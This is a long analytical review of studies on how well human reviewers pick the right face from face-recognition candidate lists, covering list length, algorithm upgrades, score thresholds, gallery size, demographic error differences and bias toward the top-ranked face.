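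Face recognition algorithms have also improved a good deal since 2015. In a later NIST benchmark, the best algorithms searched good portraits of 12 million people and failed to rank the right person first in only about one search in a thousand. Cognitec later claimed a match rate of 99.4% on 1.6 million police photographs, according to ID Tech Wire, a trade publication. If the software almost always returns the right person, nearly all missed identifications come from the reviewer. But multiplying 99% by the reviewers' hit rate from 2015 would not reliably estimate the combined accuracy, because newer software also returns different foils, and reviewers may do better or worse against them.

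Halving also leaves out false alarms, because the benchmark score only measures how well a system finds people who are in the gallery. In a passport office, nearly every list contains no match, and any face the reviewer picks from such a list belongs to an innocent person. Reviewers in this test made that mistake more than half the time. A system that missed half of all fraudulent applicants would be disappointing, but it would be unusable if it also accused half of the honest ones.

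### How far the results apply outside the test

The passport office clearly functioned, which is a good reason not to use the test's false alarm rate as an estimate for real work. An officer who checked 60 lists a day and picked someone from 53% of them would refer about 32 applicants a day to the examiners, nearly all of them honest. Presumably officers answer "none" much more readily at work than they did in the test, where half the lists contained a match.

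White and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of lists was unrealistic, which they attribute to having little time with the officers. At the press estimate of one fraudulent application in 400, an officer would see one match in nearly seven working days of checking lists. They worry that officers would miss more matches when matches are rare. That is reasonable, but officers who answer "none" more often should also raise fewer false alarms. White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into officers' daily lists, which would measure both misses and false alarms under real conditions.

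The long gap between photographs is easier to defend, since passport offices do have to work with ten-year-old pictures. But it limits how far the results apply to anyone else. A police force with recent custody photographs would have less ageing to deal with, which would make the task easier. It would also often search with stills from security cameras, which don't have to meet the strict quality rules for passport photographs, and this would make the task harder. There is no way to tell from the study which effect is larger.

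The examiners were more accurate than the reviewers, but with seven examiners, 24 reviewers and widely varying scores, the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 7 to 35 percentage points. The study also cannot separate the possible causes of the gap. White and colleagues say that the office had no formal process for selecting examiners by ability at the time, but people who believed they were good with faces may have been more likely to stay in the role. Examiners also had more training, discussed cases with one another and received feedback.

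The time limit may have held the examiners back. In a separate study with pairs of faces, Phillips, White and colleagues found that examiners' advantage was greatest when they had longer to look. Eighteen seconds for eight candidates is just over two seconds a face, which is too short for the detailed comparison examiners normally make. The limit probably mattered less for untrained people, because the students in the first experiment took ten seconds or less even without one.

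The researchers shuffled every list, so the results don't show whether reviewers trust the top of a ranked list too much. Shuffling may also have made the task harder. If software usually puts the true match first, knowing the order gives a reviewer a useful clue, which these reviewers didn't have.

### A second passport test, with four candidates

Richard Kemp and David White, two of the four researchers on the 2015 study, later published a new version of the task with other colleagues. Their paper, *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018), used the same software and passport photographs to study how an office should choose its reviewers. Its results for people working alone are a useful check on the 2015 figures.

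In two sessions a week apart, 114 students judged lists of four candidates, with 80 lists in each session and a match on half of them. The students saw the candidates one at a time beside the applicant's new photograph and rated each from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match". They then saw all four together and could change their ratings. The matching photographs were taken on average 9.6 years before the applicants' new ones, almost the same gap as for the adults in 2015.

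In the second session the students made 74.5% hits and 20.8% false alarms. Balsdon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70.5%, but with equal numbers of match-present and match-absent lists, the hit and false alarm rates imply about 77%. The difference may arise because the researchers counted a hit whenever the highest rating on a match-present list was "unsure" or above, even if it went to a foil. In that case the students chose the right face on about 62% of match-present lists and a foil on about 13%.

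Students who scored well in the first session tended to score well a week later with new faces, and the correlation between the two sessions was 0.60. Standard tests of face matching and face memory predicted scores on the lists less well, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.46.

This limits what an office can gain by hiring people who do well on such tests. Students who scored at least one standard deviation above average in the first session reached 77.9% accuracy in the second, about seven points above the whole group. Their hit rate rose only from 74.5% to 78.1%, while their false alarm rate fell from 20.8% to 13.1%. Like the examiners in 2015, they stood out more for rejecting strangers than for noticing matches. But their seven-point advantage was only about a third of the examiners' lead over reviewers, so the talent these tests measure probably does not explain all of that lead.

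The 2018 students did far better than the untrained people of 2015, who were right on 47.6% of lists and made false alarms on roughly 56% of those without a match. Ageing cannot explain the difference, because the time between photographs was about the same in both studies. The new task had half as many candidates, larger pictures and a separate judgement of each face, and any of these could have helped. The 2015 error rate of about one list in two therefore applies to that particular task, and untrained people can do considerably better with a different list and procedure.

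## 2018: what happens when the list gets longer

The two passport tests differed in more than the number of candidates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of list length. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) varied list length directly, testing inexperienced reviewers in one experiment and experienced reviewers in another.

Lists of 100 candidates led to fewer hits and more false alarms in both groups. Reviewers also took longer to answer and were less confident. According to the article's abstract, the effect of length was large and varied with the operational context. The abstract gives the direction of each change but no rates.

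Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, describe the participants in one of the experiments as Australian government employees who worked as face examiners and reviewed lists of 10, 50 or 100 images. For comparison, they mention a list of 243 that Michigan State Police reviewed in a case that ended in a wrongful arrest. But Heyer and colleagues call their experienced participants facial reviewers. The label matters because examiners did far better than reviewers in the 2015 passport test.

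Reviewers did worse at the task as a whole. A change in caution cannot explain these results, because it would have moved hits and false alarms in the same direction.

Experienced reviewers also became less accurate as lists got longer, though they may have lost less accuracy than novices. The 2011 fingerprint examiners missed matches about as often in lists of 20 as in lists of 10, but even the longer lists were short, and the examiners had to give a verdict on every candidate.

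The candidate lists may have come from software that was already old in 2018. Heyer's University of Adelaide profile includes a 2011 conference talk on candidate list size, given before face recognition moved to deep neural networks. If the experiments used software from that period, the foils probably looked less like the probe than foils on a current list would.

Argueta and colleagues cite no other experiment on list length in their 2026 review of how people judge candidate lists, so the evidence that longer lists make people less accurate comes largely from this one article.

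### Quick answers were more often right

Heyer and colleagues also found that accurate answers tended to come quickly. They explain this with a two-stage account, in which the reviewer first searches the list for the person in the probe. If one face stands out as a match, the reviewer recognises it and answers. If the search fails, the reviewer guesses, often wrongly.

On this account, a reviewer's quick answers should be mostly right, and the slower ones less accurate. Reviewers should also take longer to guess on longer lists, because they have more faces to search before giving up. The slower and less confident answers to lists of 100 fit this pattern.

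Other explanations also fit this pattern. When two photographs of the same person look much alike, a reviewer can answer quickly and correctly. When they look different, the reviewer takes longer and makes more errors, even after comparing the faces carefully to the end, so a late error would be a considered mistake rather than a guess. The pattern could also arise if the most able reviewers are the fastest, or if people find matches near the start of the list sooner and more reliably than matches near the end. Pooling lists of different lengths would strengthen the pattern, since long lists take more time and are harder.

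Correct rejections are harder to explain this way. A reviewer has to look at every face to be sure that nobody matches, so a careful "none of these" should take a long time. An early correct rejection would mean that the reviewer had dismissed the list at a glance or stopped partway through. Hits and correct rejections therefore need separate analyses.

Looking at which faces people wrongly choose would test the guessing account better than looking at how long they take to answer. People who guessed blindly would choose all the candidates about equally often, whereas people who mistakenly recognised a face would more often choose the foils most like the probe. This test could not identify every guess, because a reviewer may narrow the list to three plausible faces and then guess among those.

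These findings don't justify hurrying reviewers. A reviewer who hasn't recognised anyone after a long search would only guess sooner if given an earlier deadline. In the main fingerprint experiment, shorter comparisons were associated with more missed matches. This doesn't contradict the results from Heyer and colleagues, because the fingerprint experiment timed the comparison of two prints, while they analysed the time taken to answer a whole list.

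### Guessing alone would not raise false alarms

Guessing alone does not fully explain the effect of list length. Suppose a reviewer recognises the true match on half of the match-present lists, whatever their length. Whenever the search fails, the reviewer picks a face at random 40% of the time and otherwise answers "none". If the match is present, a random pick is correct one time in ten on a list of 10 and one time in a hundred on a list of 100. The hit rate would therefore fall only from 52% on the short list to 50.2% on the long one, and the false alarm rate would be 40% on both.

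With longer lists, this reviewer would therefore lose a few lucky hits but make no more false alarms. Heyer and colleagues found more false alarms, so people must have been more willing to choose somebody from a long list of strangers than from a short one.

One likely reason is that a longer list offers more chances of a convincing lookalike. If each foil has the same independent chance q of persuading the reviewer, the false alarm rate for a list of L candidates is

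F(L) = 1 − (1 − q)^L

If q is 1%, a reviewer would choose a stranger from about 10% of match-absent lists with 10 faces, 40% of those with 50 faces and 63% of those with 100.

The formula overestimates the growth for real lists. Software adds candidates in order of similarity, so the hundredth face should usually be less convincing than the tenth. But the software's ranking doesn't always match human judgment, so a face ranked 80th may still look right to a reviewer.

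### What a longer list has to gain

As in the passport test, the chance of finding someone who is in the gallery is the chance C that the match is on the list times the reviewer's hit rate H. A longer list therefore finds more people only if

H(long) ÷ H(short) > C(short) ÷ C(long)

In the experiments by Heyer and colleagues, the hit rate fell with lists of 100. Even a small fall can cancel the gain from a longer list. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of the people in the gallery appear in their own top 10 and 97% in their top 100. Reviewers would find fewer people with the longer list if their hit rate fell by more than about 2.1% of its former value (0.95 / 0.97 = 0.979), for example from 60% to below 58.8%. If it fell from 60% to 55%, the system would find 53% of the people in the gallery instead of 57%.

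The next example adds false alarms on match-absent lists. It covers 1,000 searches, half of them for people in the gallery. The rates are again invented.

| Illustrative outcome of 1,000 searches | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Match-present lists | 475 | 485 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 58.8% |
| People found | 285 | 285 |
| Match-absent lists | 525 | 515 |
| False alarm rate | 32% | 40% |
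| False alarms | 168 | 206 |

Both systems find 285 people, but the longer list produces 38 more false alarms. It includes the match for ten more people in the gallery, so slightly fewer lists lack a match, but the higher false alarm rate far outweighs this. The table also leaves out misidentifications, which would rise if reviewers chose foils in place of some of the matches they no longer found.

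The trade-off is much worse when matches are rare. If one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, 20,000 applications include 50 fraudulent ones. Raising the share of matches that appear on the list from 95% to 97% would show reviewers one more of those 50 matches, and they might still miss it. Each percentage point added to the false alarm rate would flag about 200 more honest applicants.

An investigator who urgently needs to identify one person may still accept those odds, particularly if a careful second check follows. But that check takes time, and the extra suspects are people the investigator might otherwise never have considered.

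### Poor photographs and matches far down the list

The strongest argument for long lists is that they help with difficult photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that reviewers will find some true matches quite far down the list, usually because one of the photographs is poor or the two were taken many years apart. Looking at 50 candidates instead of one generally cuts the rate of missed matches by up to half. These figures measure only where the software ranks the match, and NIST did not test whether people would find it.

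A longer list adds little when the police photographs are good. When Microsoft's algorithm searched recent photographs of 12 million people, it failed to put the right person first in 0.52% of searches and failed to put them in the top 50 in 0.21%. The 49 extra candidates added about three matches per thousand searches for people in the gallery. A relative fall of 0.3% in the reviewer's hit rate would cancel that gain. For NEC's algorithm, the longer list cut the miss rate from 0.31% to 0.25%, and a relative fall of 0.06% in the reviewer's hit rate would cancel the gain.

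A longer list can help more when the photographs are poor. Across eight leading algorithms, the right person was missing from rank 1 in 0.3% to 1.1% of searches with police photographs, 0.8% to 3.9% with lower-quality webcam images, and 3.3% to 8.8% with news and amateur photographs from the internet. If a list of 50 halved the misses for these internet photographs too, reviewers could fail to recognize about 2% to 5% of the matches on the list before it led to fewer identifications than the top candidate alone. Going from 10 to 100 candidates would probably gain less, because the shorter list already includes the matches ranked second to tenth.

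These break-even figures still favour long lists, because they assume that people recognise the additional matches as readily as the others. Blur or ageing that lowers a match's rank is also likely to make it harder for a person to recognise. In the earlier example, the longer list added two matches for every 100 people in the gallery. If reviewers recognised only 30% of those additional matches, compared with 60% of the rest, the gain would be 0.6 people per 100. A relative fall of about 1% in the hit rate for the other matches would cancel that gain.

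Some probe images are too poor for a longer list to help much. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) describes a point at which one-to-many matching "breaks" as blur increases or resolution falls, and false positives rise dramatically. Once the ranking has little to do with who is in the picture, the true match could be anywhere in a gallery of millions, and it would almost certainly not be among 90 more candidates.

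In a 2026 demonstration, Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using other photographs of himself. The algorithms returned the portrait at rank 1 with a high score even for a side view and for a driving licence photograph taken 17 years later. For one of the few harder photographs, only one algorithm found the portrait, at rank 15, so a list of 10 would have missed it. For another, the portrait did not appear even in the top 50. Because the demonstration used only one man's photographs, it cannot show how common either case is.

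People will look far down a list if the task gives them a reason to. In *SleuthTalk* (2026), users of a tool for identifying people in historical photographs picked candidates from a wide range of positions among hundreds of results. One of them said, "I did not just limit myself to the top." They also used clues such as uniforms, military units and places, which may indicate the right person even when the face alone does not. This doesn't show that they chose correctly, and a reviewer with only a row of similar passport photographs has much less information.

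Better software can move some low-ranked matches up the list without adding any strangers to it. When NIST searched with photographs taken 14 to 18 years after the ones in the gallery, one leading algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.4% of searches, while another failed in 5.1%. An office that often finds its matches far down the list may gain more from new software than from longer lists.

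### Shortening the list by score

A minimum match score also keeps lists short. In an example from Grother, it cuts a list of eight candidates to one. NIST's reports on individual algorithms now show how much even low minimum scores shorten the lists people have to review, according to ID Tech Wire.

But a threshold also removes true matches with low scores, including some at rank 1. With a threshold strict enough that only one match-absent search in 100 returned anyone, the eight algorithms in NIST's test missed 0.4% to 2.8% of matches for police photographs and 31% to 38% for internet photographs. A strict threshold therefore removes the most matches when investigators have the most reason to want a long list.

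Strangers whose photographs score above a strict threshold may also be harder for people to reject. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of photographs that commercial algorithms had scored as matches. Each person judged 12 pairs from one of four algorithms. Nine of the pairs showed two different people, with three pairs at each of three levels of strictness. The most lenient thresholds would accept between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and the strictest between one in 100,000 and one in a million. People caught some of the algorithms' errors at every level, but fewer at the stricter ones.

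Stricter thresholds could still reduce wrong selections overall, because the reviewer would see far fewer strangers. Edakoth and colleagues did not test this trade-off, since their participants saw one pair at a time rather than a list. They also used only three pairs of strangers per algorithm at each level, and deliberately chose the highest-scoring ones. With so few pairs, a handful of unusually similar ones could account for much of the difference between levels, no matter how many people judged them.

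## 2024: newer algorithms return closer lookalikes

Some reviewers complained that after a change to new face recognition software, the candidates looked more alike and the work became harder, even though better software finds the right person more often. Clothier, Michalski, Malec and Nowina-Krowicki (2024) tested this complaint with candidate lists from an old and a new algorithm made by the same company.

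Forty novices judged 120 lists of eight candidates, half from the older algorithm and half from the newer one. They made more errors on the newer algorithm's lists, and most of the extra errors were wrong selections. They also took longer to answer and felt less confident on those lists. The abstract gives the direction of these changes but no rates.

Reviewers slowed down, so haste cannot explain the extra errors. The kind of error also fits the complaint about closer lookalikes. If foils become more convincing, some reviewers who would have answered "none" will choose one, and so will some who would have found the match. Misses need not rise and could even fall, because a reviewer who fails to recognise the match is now more likely to choose a foil than to reject the whole list.

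The study compared one pair of algorithms, so another company's upgrade might have a larger effect or none. The participants were also novices. The passport examiners tested in 2015 were much better than other people at rejecting lookalikes, so newer software may affect them less. But the complaint came from people who do this work, and the novices' results are consistent with it.

### A bigger gallery holds more lookalikes

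The number of close lookalikes that a search can find depends first on how many people are in the gallery. If, hypothetically, one stranger in 100,000 resembled the probe closely enough to fool a reviewer, a gallery of 1 million strangers would contain about 10 such lookalikes, and a gallery of 10 million would contain about 100.

| People in the gallery | Average number of such lookalikes | Chance of at least one |
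|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 12 million | 120 | practically certain |

A gallery of a million people would hold at least eight such lookalikes, enough to fill the whole list, in almost four out of five searches. In a larger gallery, the foils on a full list can still get closer, because the software picks the best eight from 120 lookalikes instead of from ten.

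Grother names twins and siblings as one reason why some candidates recorded as other people score as high as true matches when algorithms search 12 million police photographs. Another is that the same person sometimes appears in the database under two identities. About 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin and 2.4% a fraternal one. A gallery that covers much of a country will often include a sibling of the person in the probe, but a small gallery seldom will. Grother thinks people may be better than software at telling siblings apart if the photographs are good.

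Most lookalikes also share the probe's sex and ethnic origin. In Grother's results for one algorithm, about one in 24,000 pairs of different young men from Poland scored above the threshold for a match. For a Polish man paired with a Ghanaian, the rate was about one in a million. The number of lookalikes therefore depends less on the total size of the gallery than on how many people in it share the probe's sex and ethnic origin.

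### A better algorithm is better at finding them

Even if a gallery of a million faces holds ten convincing lookalikes, the reviewer sees only those the software ranks near the top. Older algorithms may have ranked many lookalikes too low for the reviewer to see.

Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match. One algorithm gave the pair a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would equal or beat, and the other gave a score that 0.2% would. In a gallery of a million, Lennon would have ranked behind roughly 480,000 strangers with the first algorithm and 2,000 with the second. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach, so he would probably have ranked first.

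One famous face chosen for a talk is weak evidence of average performance, but the example shows what must have filled the older lists. If thousands of strangers can outscore a real match, the score reflects something other than identity, perhaps the lighting, the angle of the head or the camera. A person can often easily dismiss strangers who rank high for such reasons. An algorithm that is less affected by those differences should return strangers whose faces really are alike.

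A newer algorithm could find more true matches and still return foils that no reviewer would confuse with them, because developers train these algorithms to tell people apart, not to rank strangers by how similar they look to a human. The 2024 experiment suggests that the algorithms' similarity rankings have nevertheless moved closer to human judgments, at least for this company's algorithms and assuming the older and newer ones searched the same gallery.

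The explanation applies only to reasonably clear photographs. Grother shows that comparing a 32 by 24 pixel face image with another person's photograph can produce a high score. With a probe that poor, a stranger at the top of the list may look nothing like the person in the probe.

### Earlier signs in the passport test

White and colleagues had already concluded in 2015 that people mistook the software's foils for the probe more easily than the hand-picked foils used in 1999. The raw error rates are hard to compare because the lists differed in length. When the match was absent, untrained people chose a stranger from about 56% of eight-face lists in 2015 and about 30% of ten-face lists in 1999. The list-length formula assumes that every foil has the same independent chance of being mistaken for the probe. Under that formula, the chance per face was about 3.5% in 1999 and nearly 10% in 2015.

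The foils probably do not account for all of that increase. In the 2018 passport test, which used the same software but only four candidates, the chance of accepting each foil works out at just under 6%. The larger pictures and one-by-one judgements may have offset much of the effect of close lookalikes, although the students still accepted each foil more often than people did in 1999.

A second hint comes from the unplanned 2015 result for ethnicity, in which participants wrongly selected foils more often when the applicant was Caucasian. This may be because Caucasians make up about three-quarters of Australian passport holders. A gallery of a million would then include about 750,000 Caucasians, with the other 250,000 split among several groups. At the invented rate of one lookalike in 100,000, a Caucasian applicant would have 7.5 convincing lookalikes and anyone else at most 2.5.

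White and colleagues mention the algorithm's training as another possible reason. Earlier research had found that an algorithm's accuracy for different ethnic groups depends partly on the faces its developers used to train it. If the software was better at comparing Caucasian faces, it would also have been better at finding Caucasian lookalikes, whatever the make-up of the gallery. The ethnicity result is therefore consistent with both causes of close resemblance.

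The effect is also modest. The difference was clear for misidentifications but only borderline for false alarms (p = .052). The pattern did not differ significantly between untrained people, reviewers and examiners, as we would expect if the cause lay in the lists rather than the viewers. A stronger test of how much gallery size and algorithm each contribute would run the same probes through two algorithms, against random samples of 10,000, 100,000 and a million people from one gallery, and give all the resulting lists to reviewers.

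### How accurate the software is now

A better algorithm also puts the right person on the list more often, which counts against the reviewers' complaint. The size of this benefit depends on how accurate the software already is.

*FRVT 1:N Identification*, by the face recognition software company Neurotechnology, summarizes results from NIST's one-to-many tests as of March 2023. The table shows the lowest miss rate that any algorithm achieved in each test. In the third column, a miss is a search that did not rank the right person first. In the last column, it is a search in which the right person did not score above a strict threshold, set so that only 0.3% of searches for people not in the database returned anyone.

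| Photographs compared | Gallery | Not ranked first | Not above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police portraits | 1.6 million | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Police portraits | 12 million | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Police portraits at least 12 years apart | 3 million | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| Webcam picture and police portrait | 1.6 million | 0.54% | 0.65% |
| Side view and police portrait | 1.6 million | 5.17% | 5.89% |
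| Border photograph and visa portrait | 1.6 million | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| Border photographs at least 10 years apart | 1.6 million | 0.45% | 1.23% |
| Immigration kiosk picture and visa portrait | 1.6 million | 3.87% | 4.77% |

Increasing the gallery from 1.6 million to 12 million police portraits added only two misses per 10,000 searches, though the same increase would multiply the number of lookalikes by 7.5. The extra lookalikes cause few misses because the true match nearly always scores higher than even the closest stranger. People often cannot tell the two apart, so a larger gallery may make a reviewer's task much harder while hardly changing the benchmark results.

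Image quality affects the software far more. The kiosk camera sits above a touchscreen and photographs people looking down, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, with tall people's faces partly out of the frame. The best algorithm missed people in kiosk photos almost 50 times as often as people in good police portraits.

NIST has published more results since then. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* describes continued improvement in the July 2024 reports, with mostly the same companies at the top. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC, one of the leaders. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another leading developer, announced top results in the latest benchmark and claimed to have cut its errors in matching border photographs with visa portraits by more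 than 40% since its 2025 entry. When miss rates are this low, though, a large relative improvement finds few additional people. For example, cutting a miss rate of 0.1% by 40% adds four matches in 10,000 searches.

An agency may not have one of the best algorithms, and replacing a poor one can still bring a large gain. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology in criminal justice systems around the world* (2021) reports that the miss rates of the 274 algorithms in a NIST evaluation of that period ranged from 0.15% to 99.99%.

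The photographs in these tests also don't represent every search. Researchers who had met for a workshop at UNSW Sydney told the UK Parliament that benchmark tests use unrealistically good images and leave out the human reviewer. Grother says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed, but only if the person is in the database, the photograph there is not too old, and the image is of adequate quality and has not been manipulated. When gallery photographs dated from people's early teens and the new ones were taken ten years later, Clearview AI's algorithm of February 2024 missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when searching a gallery of 1.6 million. Some other algorithms did much better.

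Difficult photographs also need human review the most. In its 2019 report, NIST estimated that for at least 5% of images, true matches and strangers get such similar scores that a person has to decide between them. For those images, the software gives reviewers little help in telling a true match from a close lookalike.

### Why a harder list can belong to a better system

The 2015 software listed the right person in about 90% of benchmark searches, and the passport reviewers' hit rate was about 49%. If a new algorithm listed the right person 99.9% of the time, the reviewers' hit rate could fall to 44% and the system would still find as many people as before. If it fell by less, the system would find more people, even though its reviewers made more mistakes per list.

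That margin shrinks as the old software gets better. An office whose software goes from finding 99% of matches to 99.9% gains nothing if its reviewers' hit rate falls from 49% to just 48.5%. Upgrades from the software of 2015 could recover many missed matches, but future upgrades from one leading algorithm to the next will have very few left to recover, at least with good photographs, and the foils may keep getting more similar to the person being searched for.

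False alarms need a separate calculation. All the rates in the following example are invented except the 90%. The new algorithm lists the right person more often, but its closer lookalikes lower the hit rate by two points and raise the false alarm rate by five.

| Illustrative outcome | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Right person on the list, if in the gallery | 90% | 99.9% |
| Reviewers' hit rate | 50% | 48% |
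| Reviewers' false alarm rate | 20% | 25% |
| **1,000 police searches, half for people in the gallery** | | |
| People found | 225 | 240 |
| False alarms | 110 | 125 |
| **20,000 passport applications, 50 of them fraudulent** | | |
| Fraudulent applicants found | 22.5 | 24 |
| False alarms | 3,991 | 4,988 |

The police force finds 15 more people and accuses 15 more strangers, a tradeoff many investigators would accept. The passport office catches one or two more fraudsters but flags about a thousand more honest applicants, so the upgrade does not look worthwhile there. The table leaves out misidentifications, which would make the new lists look somewhat worse in both cases.

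But the passport office could list only candidates who score above a threshold, instead of always showing its reviewers eight faces. Many systems do this, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). With the best algorithm in NIST's test of border photographs taken at least ten years apart, a strict threshold would still have returned about 99% of the true matches. If the results were the same for passport photographs, about 60 of the 19,950 honest applicants would have anyone on their list. Even a reviewer who accepted a stranger from each of those lists would raise about 60 false alarms, compared with almost 4,000 under the old system.

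The 2026 experiment with pairs of photographs suggests that those 60 lists would probably be hard to judge. The office would still be far better off, because its reviewers would have avoided more than 19,000 other lists of lookalikes.

How well this solution works depends on the algorithm and the photographs. In the kiosk test, Neurotechnology's algorithm ranked the right person first in almost 95% of searches, but with the strict threshold it failed to return 24% of the matches, five times as many as the best algorithm did. An agency with similar software and photographs would have to choose between losing many matches and showing its reviewers long lists of similar-looking strangers.

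A single threshold also produces different error rates for different groups of people. Grother shows results for an algorithm with a threshold meant to return a stranger in one of every 500 match-absent searches. It did so in about one search in 16 for women from East Asia and about one in 1,300 for men from Eastern Europe. Reviewers using that system would see convincing lookalikes about 80 times as often when the probe showed an East Asian woman as when it showed an Eastern European man, so any tendency to accept lookalikes would mostly affect East Asian women.

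## 2025: whether reviewers favour the face ranked first

Every search puts some face first, even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a computer science paper, reports that the first face's score is an unreliable guide to whether the person is in the gallery. Its method instead uses the ranks of the top-ranked person's other photographs. These usually rank near the top too if that person is the right one, but tend to rank much lower if the first face is a chance lookalike.

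Reviewers may be inclined to trust the first face. An expert's affidavit published by the NACDL (2019), an association of American criminal defence lawyers, describes police lists that typically show faces in rank order, sometimes with scores beside them.

### When choosing the first face is an error

Choosing the first face often is not an error in itself. If the software ranks the right person first in 95 of 100 match-present lists, a reviewer who never makes a mistake chooses the first face 95 times. Over-picking means choosing a face because it comes first. The test is whether people choose the same face more often when it appears first than when it appears elsewhere:

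over-picking = P(people choose a face when it is first) − P(people choose the same face when it is elsewhere)

Researchers need to calculate this difference separately for matches and foils. A positive value for matches means more hits when the software is right, and a positive value for foils means more wrong selections.

Suppose ranking a face first makes reviewers five percentage points more likely to choose it, and every extra choice replaces a "none of these" answer. In 1,000 police searches, half of them for people in the gallery, reviewers would find up to 25 more people and raise 25 more false alarms. In 20,000 passport applications, 50 of them fraudulent, they would catch two or three more fraudsters and flag about 1,000 more honest applicants.

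The extra choices need not replace "none" answers. A reviewer with a match-absent list may switch from one foil to another, which implicates a different innocent person without changing the number of false alarms. On a match-present list, switching from the match in position 4 to a foil in position 1 turns a hit into a misidentification. Researchers therefore have to record which face people choose, as well as how often they choose one.

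### Resemblance alone can favour the top face

Argueta and colleagues ran an experiment on witnesses that shows why an unshuffled list is a poor test. They had 104 students learn a suspect's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men. The students then looked for him from memory among six photographs, shown one at a time in random order. In the match-absent line-ups, the researchers replaced the suspect with the stranger whom face recognition software had ranked first in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. For each suspect, the other five faces stayed the same.

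Students chose the rank 1 stranger in 8.2% of line-ups when he came from the smallest gallery, 8.7% when he came from the middle one and 20.2% when he came from the largest. With the largest gallery, he received 21 of the 65 choices, or 32%, compared with 17% for an even split among six faces. The faces were shuffled, so students could not infer the software's ranking from their order. In an unshuffled list, the same choices would have looked like a preference for first place.

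Students who would otherwise have chosen nobody also seem to have picked the convincing stranger. Correct rejections fell from about 60% with the smallest gallery to 37.5% with the largest.

The size of that jump is uncertain because each gallery condition used only a few suspects, all African-American men, and the researchers replaced two of them before testing the largest gallery. Witnesses also rely on memory, while reviewers can see the probe. But resemblance also misled Edakoth and colleagues' participants, who had both photographs in front of them and saw no scores.

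### People tend to look at the left first

Reviewers could also favour position 1 without knowing that the list is ranked. People usually start on the left when they look at a row of faces. When they search a line-up of five for a particular person, they are more likely to mistake a foil on the left for that person. They also start on the left when they look at pairs of similar line drawings of objects, so the habit is not specific to faces.

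Reading direction seems to contribute. In one experiment, Egyptians who read Arabic, which runs from right to left, saw two faces together and had to match one of them to a line-up of ten. They did better when that face was on the left of the pair, but this advantage was only a little over a third as large as it was for British readers of English.

When a candidate list is laid out like a page of English, rank 1 is at the top left, where many reviewers will look first. Shuffling the faces leaves this location effect in place but stops it from always applying to the algorithm's top candidate, who is often the closest lookalike when the list contains no match.

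### An experiment that would separate the causes

Reviewers may favour the first face because of its resemblance to the person being searched for, their looking habits, or their trust in the order or the scores. Researchers could separate these causes by showing reviewers the same faces in several displays.

| Display | What could favour the first face |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, no scores; reviewers know the order is random | Looking habits |
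| Shuffled, no scores; reviewers believe the list is ranked | Looking habits and trust in the order |
| Shuffled, with random scores; reviewers know the order is random | Looking habits; trust in the scores would favour the highest score, wherever it appears |
| The software's own order, no scores; reviewers know the list is ranked | Looking habits, trust in the order and resemblance |

Comparing the first two displays would isolate trust in the order, because the faces and the layout would be the same. Some lists would contain no match, and the others would have the match at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. If reviewers stop at the first acceptable face, they should make fewer hits as the match moves down, and most misidentifications should be of foils above it. If they look at every face but doubt the lower-ranked ones, they should instead miss more matches without choosing a foil.

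The experiment would also have to give reviewers a reason to trust the ranking, because people who seldom find the match at the top will soon learn to ignore the order. Researchers could begin with ordinary lists, in which the match is usually first, and then mix in the altered ones. The 2011 fingerprint study partly did this by putting half of its matches at the top.

Such an experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose people choose a certain kind of foil 10% of the time when it is lower in the list and 15% of the time when it is first. About 700 lists with the foil first and 700 with it lower down would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the lists can be treated as independent. The 24 facial reviewers in the 2015 passport study checked 4,320 lists between them.

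### Three innocent men with random scores

The most similar test with faces used far fewer lists. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, psychologists Stewart and Kukucka tested 149 American adults recruited online. Participants believed they were comparing two face recognition programs.

Each participant saw one surveillance image of a man described as an armed robber, along with three candidates. The researchers had found the candidates by searching the web for similar faces, so all three were presumably innocent. Each candidate appeared beside the surveillance image with a "biometric confidence score", and participants learned that a higher score meant greater similarity according to the algorithm. They rated each man's similarity to the man in the surveillance image from 1 to 7, with no time limit, then chose one of the three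 or "none of them".

The scores were always 98, 90 and 84, but the computer shuffled the three faces for each participant, so any face could receive any score. Differences in resemblance should therefore even out across the group.

| Score beside the face | Average similarity rating | Times chosen | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 38 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 35 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 37 | 33.6% |

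Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar, and the differences in ratings were larger than chance would easily explain. Yet they chose the three faces almost equally often (p = .938). In all, 110 participants (73.8%) chose an innocent man.

Stewart and Kukucka present the task as a test of deference to the score. But they report that the first candidate always scored 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so the higher ratings could come from the score, the place on the page or both. Although the raw data are public, no reanalysis could separate the two causes because they never varied independently.

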